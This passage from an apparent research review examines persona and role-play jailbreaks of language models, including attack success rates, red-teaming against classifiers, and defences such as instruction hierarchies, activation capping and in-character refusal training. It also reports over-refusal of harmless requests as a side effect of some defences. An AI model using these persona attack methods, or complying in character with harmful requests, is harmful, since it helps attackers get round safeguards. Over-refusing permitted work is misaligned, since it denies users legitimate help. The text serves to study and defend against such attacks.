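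Suppressing sycophancy improved some safety measures and worsened others, showing no consistent link between sycophancy and refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest steering cut measured sycophancy from at least 89% to 27.9%. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe answers on a second benchmark fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate stayed at 48%, a second measure improved from 67% to 61%, and a third worsened from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

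Suppressing hallucination had a far larger effect. It cut the HarmBench rate from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama, from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% on Qwen2.5-14B, although the models still hallucinated at 70% or more on the study's scale. Before suppression, Llama's HarmBench rate was 61% after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data itself weakened refusal and that the vector mostly prevented this. They didn't report refusal rates for the models before any of this training, so it's unclear whether the sycophancy data also weakened refusal.

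In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) took the opposite approach, making models unsafe and then measuring their personality. They made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each unsafe in three separate ways: training the model on harmful answers, rewarding it for generating harmful answers, and erasing the refusal direction from its weights. All three methods raised harmful compliance close to the top of a five-point scale.

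The unsafe models ended up with different personality scores, which is evidence against the idea that their compliance came from an agreeable personality. Training on harmful answers changed the questionnaire scores most, and the other two methods changed them moderately. The rewarded version of Qwen scored close to the original on the Big Five questionnaires, although it answered nearly every request. When asked, it still judged the requests to be against safety rules. The large shift after training on harmful answers may not be a change of character, because that training badly damaged the models in general. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, and a model in that state may not give meaningful answers to a personality questionnaire.

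## Whether stronger instruction-following raises susceptibility

A persona prompt is an instruction, so a model that follows instructions well should also play an assigned persona well. Liu and Lin argue that this makes the model easier to jailbreak, because it takes on the role more fully and the role makes refusing out of character. They call this the "alignment paradox", since the skill that makes the model useful also helps the attacker. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI accept a weaker version of the idea in *IH-Challenge* (2026), where they write that training models to follow instructions can nudge them to comply with malicious requests.

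Playing a role more faithfully makes a model easier to jailbreak only for some roles. A considerate, careful person would refuse to help with a crime, so a model that plays such a person faithfully should refuse more often. Better instruction-following might therefore widen the gap in refusal rates between safe and dangerous personas without making models easier to jailbreak overall.

### Role-playing, obedience and capability

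Papers on this question tend to conflate skill at holding a role, readiness to obey the user, and general capability (performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning). Newer and larger models often have more of several of these at once, but a model can have a lot of one and little of another.

In an experiment by Yi and colleagues, models with better general chat ability were not better at playing villains. The researchers ranked 18 models by how well they played villains and compared this with the models' scores on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. GLM-4.6 played villains best but was only tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode shared first place on Arena and came fourteenth as a villain. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation was about zero. Villains are a special case because safety training works against playing them,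 but they are also the roles in which skilled acting would be most dangerous.

*Blind Compliance* (2026) argues that training on human ratings makes the rater's approval a model's main goal, ahead of truth or ethical judgement, and that persona jailbreaks exploit this. But raters can also reward refusals, and developers train models on those ratings. A model with that goal would then comply with a harmful request only if the persona made the request resemble ones for which raters had rewarded compliance.

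### Training a model to play roles

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested role-playing skill more directly in *Beware of Your Po!*. They trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each to play a different character. The average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, and the refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. Refusals fell most for villainous characters.

This looks like the predicted trade-off, but further training on harmless text can weaken refusals even when the text has nothing to do with roles. The study has no control trained on an equal amount of ordinary text, so it can't rule out this explanation. Its role-play score measures word overlap with reference answers, which is weak evidence of whether a model stays in character under pressure.

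Zhao and colleagues then tried to keep the role-playing skill without losing safety. Their method finds training examples that a model prompted to be unsafe would favour more strongly than a model prompted only to play the role. It then penalises changes to the model's original behaviour on those examples. The table shows averages over ten characters. The plain requests come from three sets of harmful questions, and the last column averages five kinds of jailbreak.

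| Model and training | Role-play score | Refused plain requests | Refused under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 21.5 | 95.1% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary role-play training | 26.6 | 73.0% | 46.1% |
| Safety-aware training | 26.9 | 87.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 18.8 | 94.3% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary role-play training | 26.4 | 81.3% | 47.3% |
| Safety-aware training | 26.3 | 92.0% | 54.5% |
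| Gemma-2-9B, original | 19.9 | 98.1% | 30.4% |
| Ordinary role-play training | 28.6 | 91.4% | 35.9% |
| Safety-aware training | 28.7 | 95.2% | 39.5% |

The two kinds of training produced almost the same role-play scores but quite different refusal rates, so most of the loss in safety was not necessary for better role-play. Ordinary role-play training made only Llama more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Qwen and Gemma refused jailbreak prompts slightly more often than before, although their role-play scores had risen by 40% or more.

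### The claim of inverse scaling

Liu and Lin tested their attack, HPM, on three families of models at different sizes. They reported "inverse scaling", meaning that larger models were as vulnerable as smaller ones or slightly more so, and attributed it to larger models' better instruction-following. The table gives the attack's success rates.

| Model size | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
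| 7–9 billion parameters | 96.0% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| 14 billion | 95.4% | 95.0% | – |
| 32 billion | 96.3% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

The rates barely change within each family, differing by at most 1.5 percentage points. With 100 requests per model, the difference between two rates near 95% has a standard error of about 3 points. The rate falls and then recovers across the Qwen2.5 models, and it rises and then falls slightly across the Qwen3 models. The "positive correlation" that Liu and Lin report for GLM is based on two models.

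The rates are also so close to 100% that the test could have missed a real effect. If size raised the log-odds of compliance by 0.5, a rate of 96% would become 97.5%, a change too small to detect with 100 requests. The table therefore can't rule out inverse scaling, but it provides no evidence for it.

Liu and Lin also did not measure instruction-following. They inferred it from model size, although standard tests exist, such as IFEval, which gives models instructions whose results a program can check. They also cite DeepSeek-V3's high compliance score after the attack as support for the paradox. That score describes how the model behaved once attacked, so it can't show that prior skill at following instructions caused the compliance.

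Their comparison across developers is no more convincing. They link capability to vulnerability because HPM worked best against DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, but it also worked better against the older GPT-3.5-turbo than against GPT-4o-mini or Gemini-2-Flash.

### Reasoning and web search

Adding reasoning or web search lowered HPM's success rate, the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability made models more vulnerable. The attack still succeeded in 77.5% of cases against DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compared with 96.8% against DeepSeek-V3, which does not write out its reasoning first. R1's training differed in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, and the two reasoning models tested with personas alone showed no clear advantage.

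Liu and Lin emphasise how much vulnerability remained. They say that web search supplies facts, whereas their attack works through social pressure, and that models used their reasoning to justify complying. Models may well do this in some conversations, but that would support the alignment paradox only if reasoning increased compliance overall, and in this study reasoning came with less compliance.

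### When the target is more capable than the attacker

A much larger experiment found that capable models are generally harder to jailbreak. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, covering 29 targets. The four attacks included PAIR and a version of PAP, the persuasive rewordings that Liu and Lin also tested. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers first removed the attacker models' safety training so that none would refuse to take part.

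They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers, but they were also harder targets. What best predicted success was the gap between the two:

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores, written as fractions. The median relationship across targets was

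$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

For an attacker that scores 62%, the formula predicts an ASR of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and 9% against a target that scores 80%. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models predicted the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI fairly well.

The formula may explain why Liu and Lin's success rates varied so little with model size. Their attacker was usually GPT-4o, which is more capable than most of the models in their size test. Against such targets, a strong attacker can succeed close to 100% of the time at every size. A weaker attacker would be more likely to reveal a difference between sizes.

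Panfilov and colleagues left the three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B out of the median because they were far more robust than expected for their capability. Heavy safety training is the likely reason, and Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety, so the correlation between capability and robustness doesn't prove that capability itself protects models.

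Panfilov and colleagues gave every target model the system prompt written for Llama 2, to set a common standard of safety. A model that follows instructions better would also follow that prompt better. The experiment therefore shows that capable models resist attacks when their system prompt favours safety, but not whether they resist when it gives them a persona that is eager to please.

Repeated attempts also seem to succeed sooner against weaker models. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) found that under an optimised attack, the chance that every attempt would fail dropped much faster with extra attempts on Llama-3.2-3B than on a stronger GPT model. But when *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted short irrelevant thoughts into models' reasoning, larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, or did worse.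 A chatbot user normally can't write into the model's reasoning, so this weakness differs from the one a persona might exploit.

Studies of prompt injection, in which text from a user or document is meant to override a model's original task, come closer to measuring instruction-following itself. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) found that neither size nor instruction-following ability reliably correlated with robustness. The less robust models tended to focus on the end of the prompt rather than the whole. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025), a small comparison of older models, concluded that safety training mattered more than size. Both results are evidence against a simple rule that models good at following instructions are easy to hijack.

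### Instruction tuning and social pressure

The closest test of instruction tuning under social pressure uses facts instead of harmful requests. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They asked questions with one true and one false option, then repeated them with pressure towards the false one, such as a confident user or supposed expert endorsing it. They kept only questions on which the model preferred the true option without pressure.

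On the same questions, the original models switched to the false answer 23.3% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 16.3%. Tuning made the model more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among models below 7 billion parameters, tuning typically raised the switching rate under the most effective kind of pressure by about 42 percentage points when it did harm, and typically lowered it by 9 points when it helped.

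De Marez and colleagues also explain how tuning could make a model respond more strongly to pressure and still give way less often. They measure a model's preference for the truth as

$$S=\ln P(\text{true answer})-\ln P(\text{false answer})$$

Pressure lowers $S$, and the model switches when $S$ falls below zero. Instruction tuning increased the starting value of $S$ by a median of 10.75. After tuning, pressure also lowered $S$ by about 2.67 more, but the higher starting value usually outweighed this. Relative to the spread of each model's $S$ values, tuned models were not clearly more or less sensitive to pressure.

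The same could be true of refusals. Instruction tuning might make a persona more effective at eliciting compliance, while safety training makes the model's initial refusal firmer. An attack success rate would show only the net result. However, a model that sticks to a fact under pressure may still comply with a harmful request. "Instruction tuning" here also covers all training after pretraining, including any safety training. The study compares tuned with untuned models without measuring how well each follows instructions.

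### Following the right instructions

The main reply to the alignment paradox is that following instructions well includes knowing which ones to follow when they conflict. A good employee helps customers but won't open the safe when one asks. On this view, a model that drops its rules at a user's request has followed instructions badly.

Developers train this skill through an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, proposed the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranking system prompts above users' messages, and users' messages above text from tools such as web search. When instructions were compatible, they split a request into parts, placed them at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it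 had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed. A user's instruction to become a character without rules is one that conflicts with higher-ranked instructions.

The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on every main test. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, though the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

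Guo and colleagues applied a newer version of this training to GPT-5 mini. In one example of their tasks, the system prompt bans a word and a lower-ranked message is written to make the model use it. An attacker model wrote these messages and revised them by testing them on GPT-5 mini during training, and a program checked each answer. The tasks were kept easy so that the model would fail because it obeyed the wrong source, not because the task was too hard.

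Human testers with cash incentives broke the original model's rules on 36.2% of tasks. After training, they succeeded on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task (52 on average, up from 33). When the system prompt contained a safety policy, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though the training tasks included no jailbreaks. The model also became better at following system-prompt instructions, whereas the alignment paradox predicts that a model that follows instructions better will be easier to turn against its rules. However, in ordinary chat, judges preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

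Hierarchy training is still imperfect. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that recent tests of commercial models found the ranking of instructions unreliable, because a model can give too much weight to the user's request even when a higher-ranked instruction forbids it.

### When the deployer sets the persona

The hierarchy protects most clearly against personas that users supply. It may do much less when the deployer chose the persona. Guo and colleagues' definition shows why. Start with $B_0$, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranking. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that source $i$ allows, then

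$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if at least one response remains}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. If an airline's system prompt contains only an instruction to be warm and accommodating, a friendly answer to a passenger's harmful request satisfies both the airline's instruction and the passenger's request. Because the two don't conflict, any refusal has to come from the model's separate safety training or from a rule ranked above the airline's.

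Hierarchy training could even make a model stick more firmly to its persona. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the system prompt casts the model as a talkative monkey obsessed with sport climbing, and a user tries to make it say a forbidden phrase. The original model says it, while the trained one replies that it only wants to talk about climbing. That is what the deployer wanted, but the same firmness could help an attacker if the character were one that gives in easily. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data also teaches models to obey the system prompt, since the conversations in it nearly always show models doing so.

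Even an everyday role in the system prompt can weaken a model's refusals. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports that one such role raised the success rate of a fixed attack on one model by 50 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that the training helps even here. Wallace and colleagues put their test jailbreaks in the system prompt, the highest-ranked position, so the improvement can't have come from ranking the system prompt above the user. The model may have learned more generally to resist text that looks like an attack, which would also explain why it more often refused harmless prompts that resembled attacks. But a friendly persona doesn't look like an attack, so this resistance may not extend to it.

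A developer can instead place its own safety rules above anything a deployer writes, as OpenAI does in its stated policy. But Guo and colleagues' training did not improve the model's score for conflicts between OpenAI's system messages and a deployer's instructions, which stayed at 0.86, while its score for conflicts between a deployer and a user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a ranking with five levels, in which breaking a higher-level rule counts as a more serious error. According to the paper, published training methods had stopped at three or four levels.

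### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures instruction-following, how fully a model takes on a persona, and jailbreak success in the same models. To test the argument, researchers would make several versions of one base model, with increasing amounts of instruction tuning but the same safety training. They would then score each version on a test such as IFEval and have judges rate how strongly it expresses an assigned personality in harmless conversation.

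Next, they would send harmful requests to each version with an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one, a role with no personality, and no role. The attack should be weak enough to keep success rates well below 100%, since Liu and Lin's results at that level left no room for a difference. The judge should also check whether answers are usable, because a poorly tuned model might fail to help an attacker through incompetence alone.

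If the argument is right, versions that follow instructions better will express the persona more strongly, so the agreeable persona will raise their log-odds of compliance by more. If compliance rises just as much without a persona, general obedience is the better explanation. If the agreeable persona raises compliance while a conscientious one lowers it, and both effects grow with tuning, then instruction-following amplifies whatever character the prompt describes. Testing each persona separately in the system prompt and in the user's message would show how much the effect depends on who sets the persona.

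Parts of this design already exist. De Marez and colleagues note that OLMo 2, an open model family, is the only one of the six they tested whose developers released every stage of training at matched sizes. Those stages don't hold safety training constant, but they would allow a first test with little effort. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B towards several different objectives and tracked attack success under role-play and other jailbreaks as training went on. But it started from a model that already followed instructions, so the early stages of training, when instruction-following changes most, still need testing.

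## Defences and how well they hold

A developer can defend a model through its prompt, its internal activations, its training, or a separate classifier that checks the conversation. Any of these can lower the attack success rate simply by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. How often the defended model refuses harmless requests or gives weaker answers therefore matters as much as the drop in successful attacks.

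### Instructions added to the prompt

The easiest defence is to add text to the prompt. Liu and Lin tested four versions against HPM, their profiled attack. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to answer responsibly, and goal prioritisation adds one to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The other two, PAT and RPO, add text that an algorithm has optimised to make known jailbreaks fail.

With no defence, HPM's success rate averaged 89.3% across five targets, using the lower of the two published default rates for GPT-4o-mini. Self-Reminder cut the average to 83.4% and goal prioritisation cut it to 82.7%. PAT and RPO left it at about 88%, a drop that could be due to chance. Liu and Lin suggest that the optimised text in PAT and RPO failed because its developers had tuned it against attacks that look nothing like a fluent conversation.

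The reminders may be more effective than they look, because the starting success rate was so close to 100%. Goal prioritisation lowered the log-odds of compliance by about 0.56, which would reduce a 50% success rate to 36%. But the same two researchers designed the attack and tested the defences. Their results table also covers only attack success, so it doesn't show whether the reminders made the targets refuse harmless requests too.

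Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) found a similarly modest effect in *Knowing-but-Doing*. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to notice and reject the argument that staying in character required it to comply, the success rate of role-play jailbreaks fell from 44.3% to 35.5%, or by about 0.37 in log-odds. With SafePath, which opens a model's written reasoning with a short safety reminder, the success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 25.8% to 33.0%.

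Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, built a more elaborate prompt for role-playing products. An attacker model writes harmful requests aimed at a particular character, a defender model answers in character, and a judge model checks whether the answer is safe and true to the character. When the defender fails, a language model uses the failure to write general safety rules, notes on how this character would refuse, and sample answers. The defender looks up the relevant guidance before it answers. The method doesn't retrain the model, so it also works on closed models.

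The headline jailbreak results are weak evidence about personality-based attacks because they average two attacks that hide requests in ciphers and computer code. In a smaller, more relevant test, an attacker with 1,000 rounds of practice wrote 100 harmful requests. The model refused 62% of them without the defender's guidance and 76% with guidance from 1,000 rounds of defence. The other 24% got through even though the defender had practised against this same attacker.

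The guidance also made the characters more convincing. The score of Kimi K2, a large open model, rose from 24.6 to 35.4 on a role-play benchmark, mostly because of the sample answers. The benchmarks don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it is unknown how many needless refusals the guidance causes.

Liao and colleagues also report better results than the safety-aware role-play training of Zhao and colleagues, but they applied that training to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and their own method to far larger ones. Even with no defence, Kimi K2 refused more of the cipher and code attacks than any of the trained models did.

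### Keeping the model near its default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to limit how far a persona can move a model from its usual behaviour. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same set of questions, both as the default assistant and while playing each of 275 characters, then averaged the activations for each role. The characters' averages varied most between assistant-like roles, such as consultant and reviewer, and fanciful ones, such as ghost and bard. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average across characters to the default assistant's average.

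Their defence, activation capping, sets a limit on movement away from the assistant end:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $h$ is the model's state, $v$ is the axis (with length 1), $h\cdot v$ is the state's position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Capping changes a state only if its position is below $\tau$, whereas ordinary steering pushes every state by the same amount. For example, if the position is 3 and $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $2v$ to bring the position up to 5.

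Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 persona jailbreak prompts that Shah and colleagues created in 2023. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the harmful questions alone succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. On Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

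A 60% cut from rates that high still leaves roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be somewhat smaller. Holding a model near its default character is most likely to harm its role-play or make it refuse needlessly, and none of the four benchmarks measures either. Lu and colleagues describe one conversation in which the capped Qwen still took on an unethical role but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. None of the three models was among the strongest of its time, and Lu and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off.

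The same study suggests that a persona's distance from the default makes a model more likely to answer harmful questions, and that the persona's traits then affect how the model responds. Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations in which the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question, then followed each with 440 different harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

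Agreeableness appears at the safe end of this axis. When Lu and colleagues steered two models that had not yet been trained as assistants towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. This counts somewhat against the idea that agreeableness itself is the weakness, although mentions of helpful professional roles also changed.

### Detecting a change of character

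Developers could also use such directions to detect when a model drifts away from its assistant persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell. A monitor would need to check every turn because a model can move quickly in either direction.

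Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are similar directions for single traits such as sycophancy. Lu and colleagues describe them as a way to monitor a model's character and detect changes caused by further training. It would be hard to decide which changes in agreeableness should trigger a warning, though, because the studies have conflicting results on whether a rise or a fall signals danger. A developer would first have to learn which changes precede harmful answers in the model being monitored.

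### Training refusal to ignore the persona

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model whose instructions to follow. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, instead trained models to treat a harmful request the same way whatever persona comes with it. They use the model's own behaviour without a persona as the standard, and penalise any departure from it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{p,q}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid p,q)\bigr)\right]$$

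In this formula, $q$ is a harmful request, $p$ is a persona, and $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each possible answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities with the persona differ from those without it, and is zero when they match. Training holds the no-persona probabilities fixed at each step, so the model can't reduce the penalty by becoming less safe without a persona. The full method also trains the model to prefer safe answers over harmful ones and to keep answering ordinary requests.

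The researchers tested it with personas that were not in the training data. The personas started as Myers–Briggs personality types, and an automated search then made them more effective as jailbreaks. The table shows averages over seven sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

| Model and training | Attack success with unseen personas | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.1% | 5.4% |
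| Preference training only | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| Supervised training only | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Preference training only | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Supervised training only | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Full method | 5.2% | 17.9% |

On Qwen, the full method was much safer than supervised training and refused half as many harmless requests. On Llama, the choice is less clear, because the full method was 2.3 points safer but its refusal rate on harmless requests was 2.1 points higher.

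Most of the protection came from including persona jailbreaks in otherwise standard safety training. Without the persona penalty, the method still reduced the attack success rate to 9.9% on Qwen and 7.2% on Llama. Adding the penalty nearly halved the remaining rate on Qwen.

Role-play scores barely changed, and strict instruction-following scores fell by at most about two percentage points. A model can evidently lose most of its vulnerability to these personas and still follow instructions and play characters almost as well as before. This is evidence against the strong version of the alignment paradox, at least for small models and single messages.

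### Refusing in character

Companies that sell role-play want to avoid stock refusals because they break character. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse in character, using a method they call MD-Shield.

Evidence suggests that models often recognise a danger and comply anyway. When four models that show their reasoning played villains under a role-play attack, their written reasoning included the risk in 69% of cases on average. In 73%, it included the argument that staying in character required the model to comply. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives an answer, but this result fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that role-play leaves a model's recognition of harm largely intact.

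Playing a good character faithfully seems to strengthen refusal. On the larger Qwen3-32B, harmful requests succeeded 58% of the time with no character, 16% when the model played heroes in a rewritten scenario, and 86% when it played villains.

The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite successful jailbreaks as refusals in the character's voice, with reasoning that separates real harm from fiction. They kept 180 of these and mixed in ordinary role-play to make the training data. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 8.6% on new requests to characters the model had trained on, and from 7.8% to 4.4% with unfamiliar characters. The rates for unfamiliar characters fit a test of 90 cases, which would mean a drop from seven successes to four, too few to show that the defence works beyond the characters used in training.

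The test closest to social pressure used persuasive rewordings from the collection by Zeng and colleagues, and on it the rate fell from 40.7% to 6.0%. Qin and colleagues had also drawn their own benchmark's tasks from that collection, so the model may have trained on similar requests.

RealSafe-R1, a model with general safety training, had a rate of 0% on the rewordings and 5.0% on the familiar characters, both lower than MD-Shield's. But MD-Shield stayed in character better, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for fidelity to the role on a separate role-play test, compared with 0.70 for RealSafe-R1 and 0.43 for STAR-1, another safety-trained model. Qin and colleagues didn't test conversations of several turns, where a character that refuses once might still give way later.

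### Training on personality statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, used personality traits to make models safer. Their training data consists of 66 statements from a public pool of psychology questionnaire items and contains no harmful requests. Each statement describes someone careless, disagreeable or emotionally unstable, such as "I insult people." The model learns to disagree with each statement while an algorithm alters its activations to push it towards agreeing. This approach, called latent adversarial training, normally uses thousands of harmful prompts. With the personality statements, it takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

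On Qwen3-8B, the training cut the success rates of plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to zero or nearly zero, with little change in knowledge and mathematics scores. However, the model also refused more harmless requests. On a set of 1,000 that sound harmful, its refusal rate rose from 53% to 66%, compared with 99% after adversarial training on harmful prompts. The set consists of requests chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly, so all three rates would be far lower in ordinary use.

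None of the five jailbreaks targets personality. Results on Mistral-7B, a model with weaker safety training, suggest that fluent attacks are harder to stop. The success rates of three of the automated attacks fell from above 70% to between 1% and 3%. PAIR and a related method, TAP, whose prompts read naturally, still succeeded 25% and 17% of the time, and plain harmful requests succeeded 33% of the time. Merzouk and colleagues trained this model for only 8 steps, compared with 30 for Qwen, and did not adjust the method for it, so longer training might work better.

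The method is weak evidence that agreeableness protects a model. It teaches the model to reject disagreeable descriptions of itself, but it trains three traits together, and control versions could also reach low attack success rates. These controls used shuffled answers, traits unrelated to safety, or even the reverse of the desired answers. Reaching those low rates severely damaged the model's general ability, and a damaged model may fail to help an attacker simply because it can't. When the researchers compared versions at an attack success rate of about 5%, the main method kept at least 19% more of its score on a knowledge test than any other. The choice of statements therefore clearly affects how much general ability the model loses, but much of the protection may come from the adversarial training itself.

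### Classifiers outside the model

A separate classifier does not have to adopt the target model's persona, because it reads the persona as part of the text it judges. Its task stays the same whatever character the target plays. If an obliging character gives instructions for a chemical weapon, the classifier has to recognise the instructions and can ignore the character's reasons for giving them.

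*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of this kind from Anthropic. One classifier checks what the user sends and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Both are trained on artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real user requests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save money, the system screens every exchange with a cheap check and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger check. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower.

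Anthropic also paid people to attack its classifiers. Over more than 1,700 hours, no one found a single method that got the final system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the paid programme eventually found such methods for an earlier version with the same two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The testers could use any approach, and the published rates combine all approaches, so the results don't show how well the classifiers stop personality-based attacks.

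The final system also depends partly on the target model. Its first stage is a low-compute probe of the target's activations, and a persona changes those activations. The second stage combines a probe with an external classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues found this combination more robust than either alone.

A larger limitation for this subject is that the classifiers were not built to catch hateful content or disinformation, which the 2023 persona attacks were most successful at producing. Anthropic trained and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a single detailed answer could do great damage.
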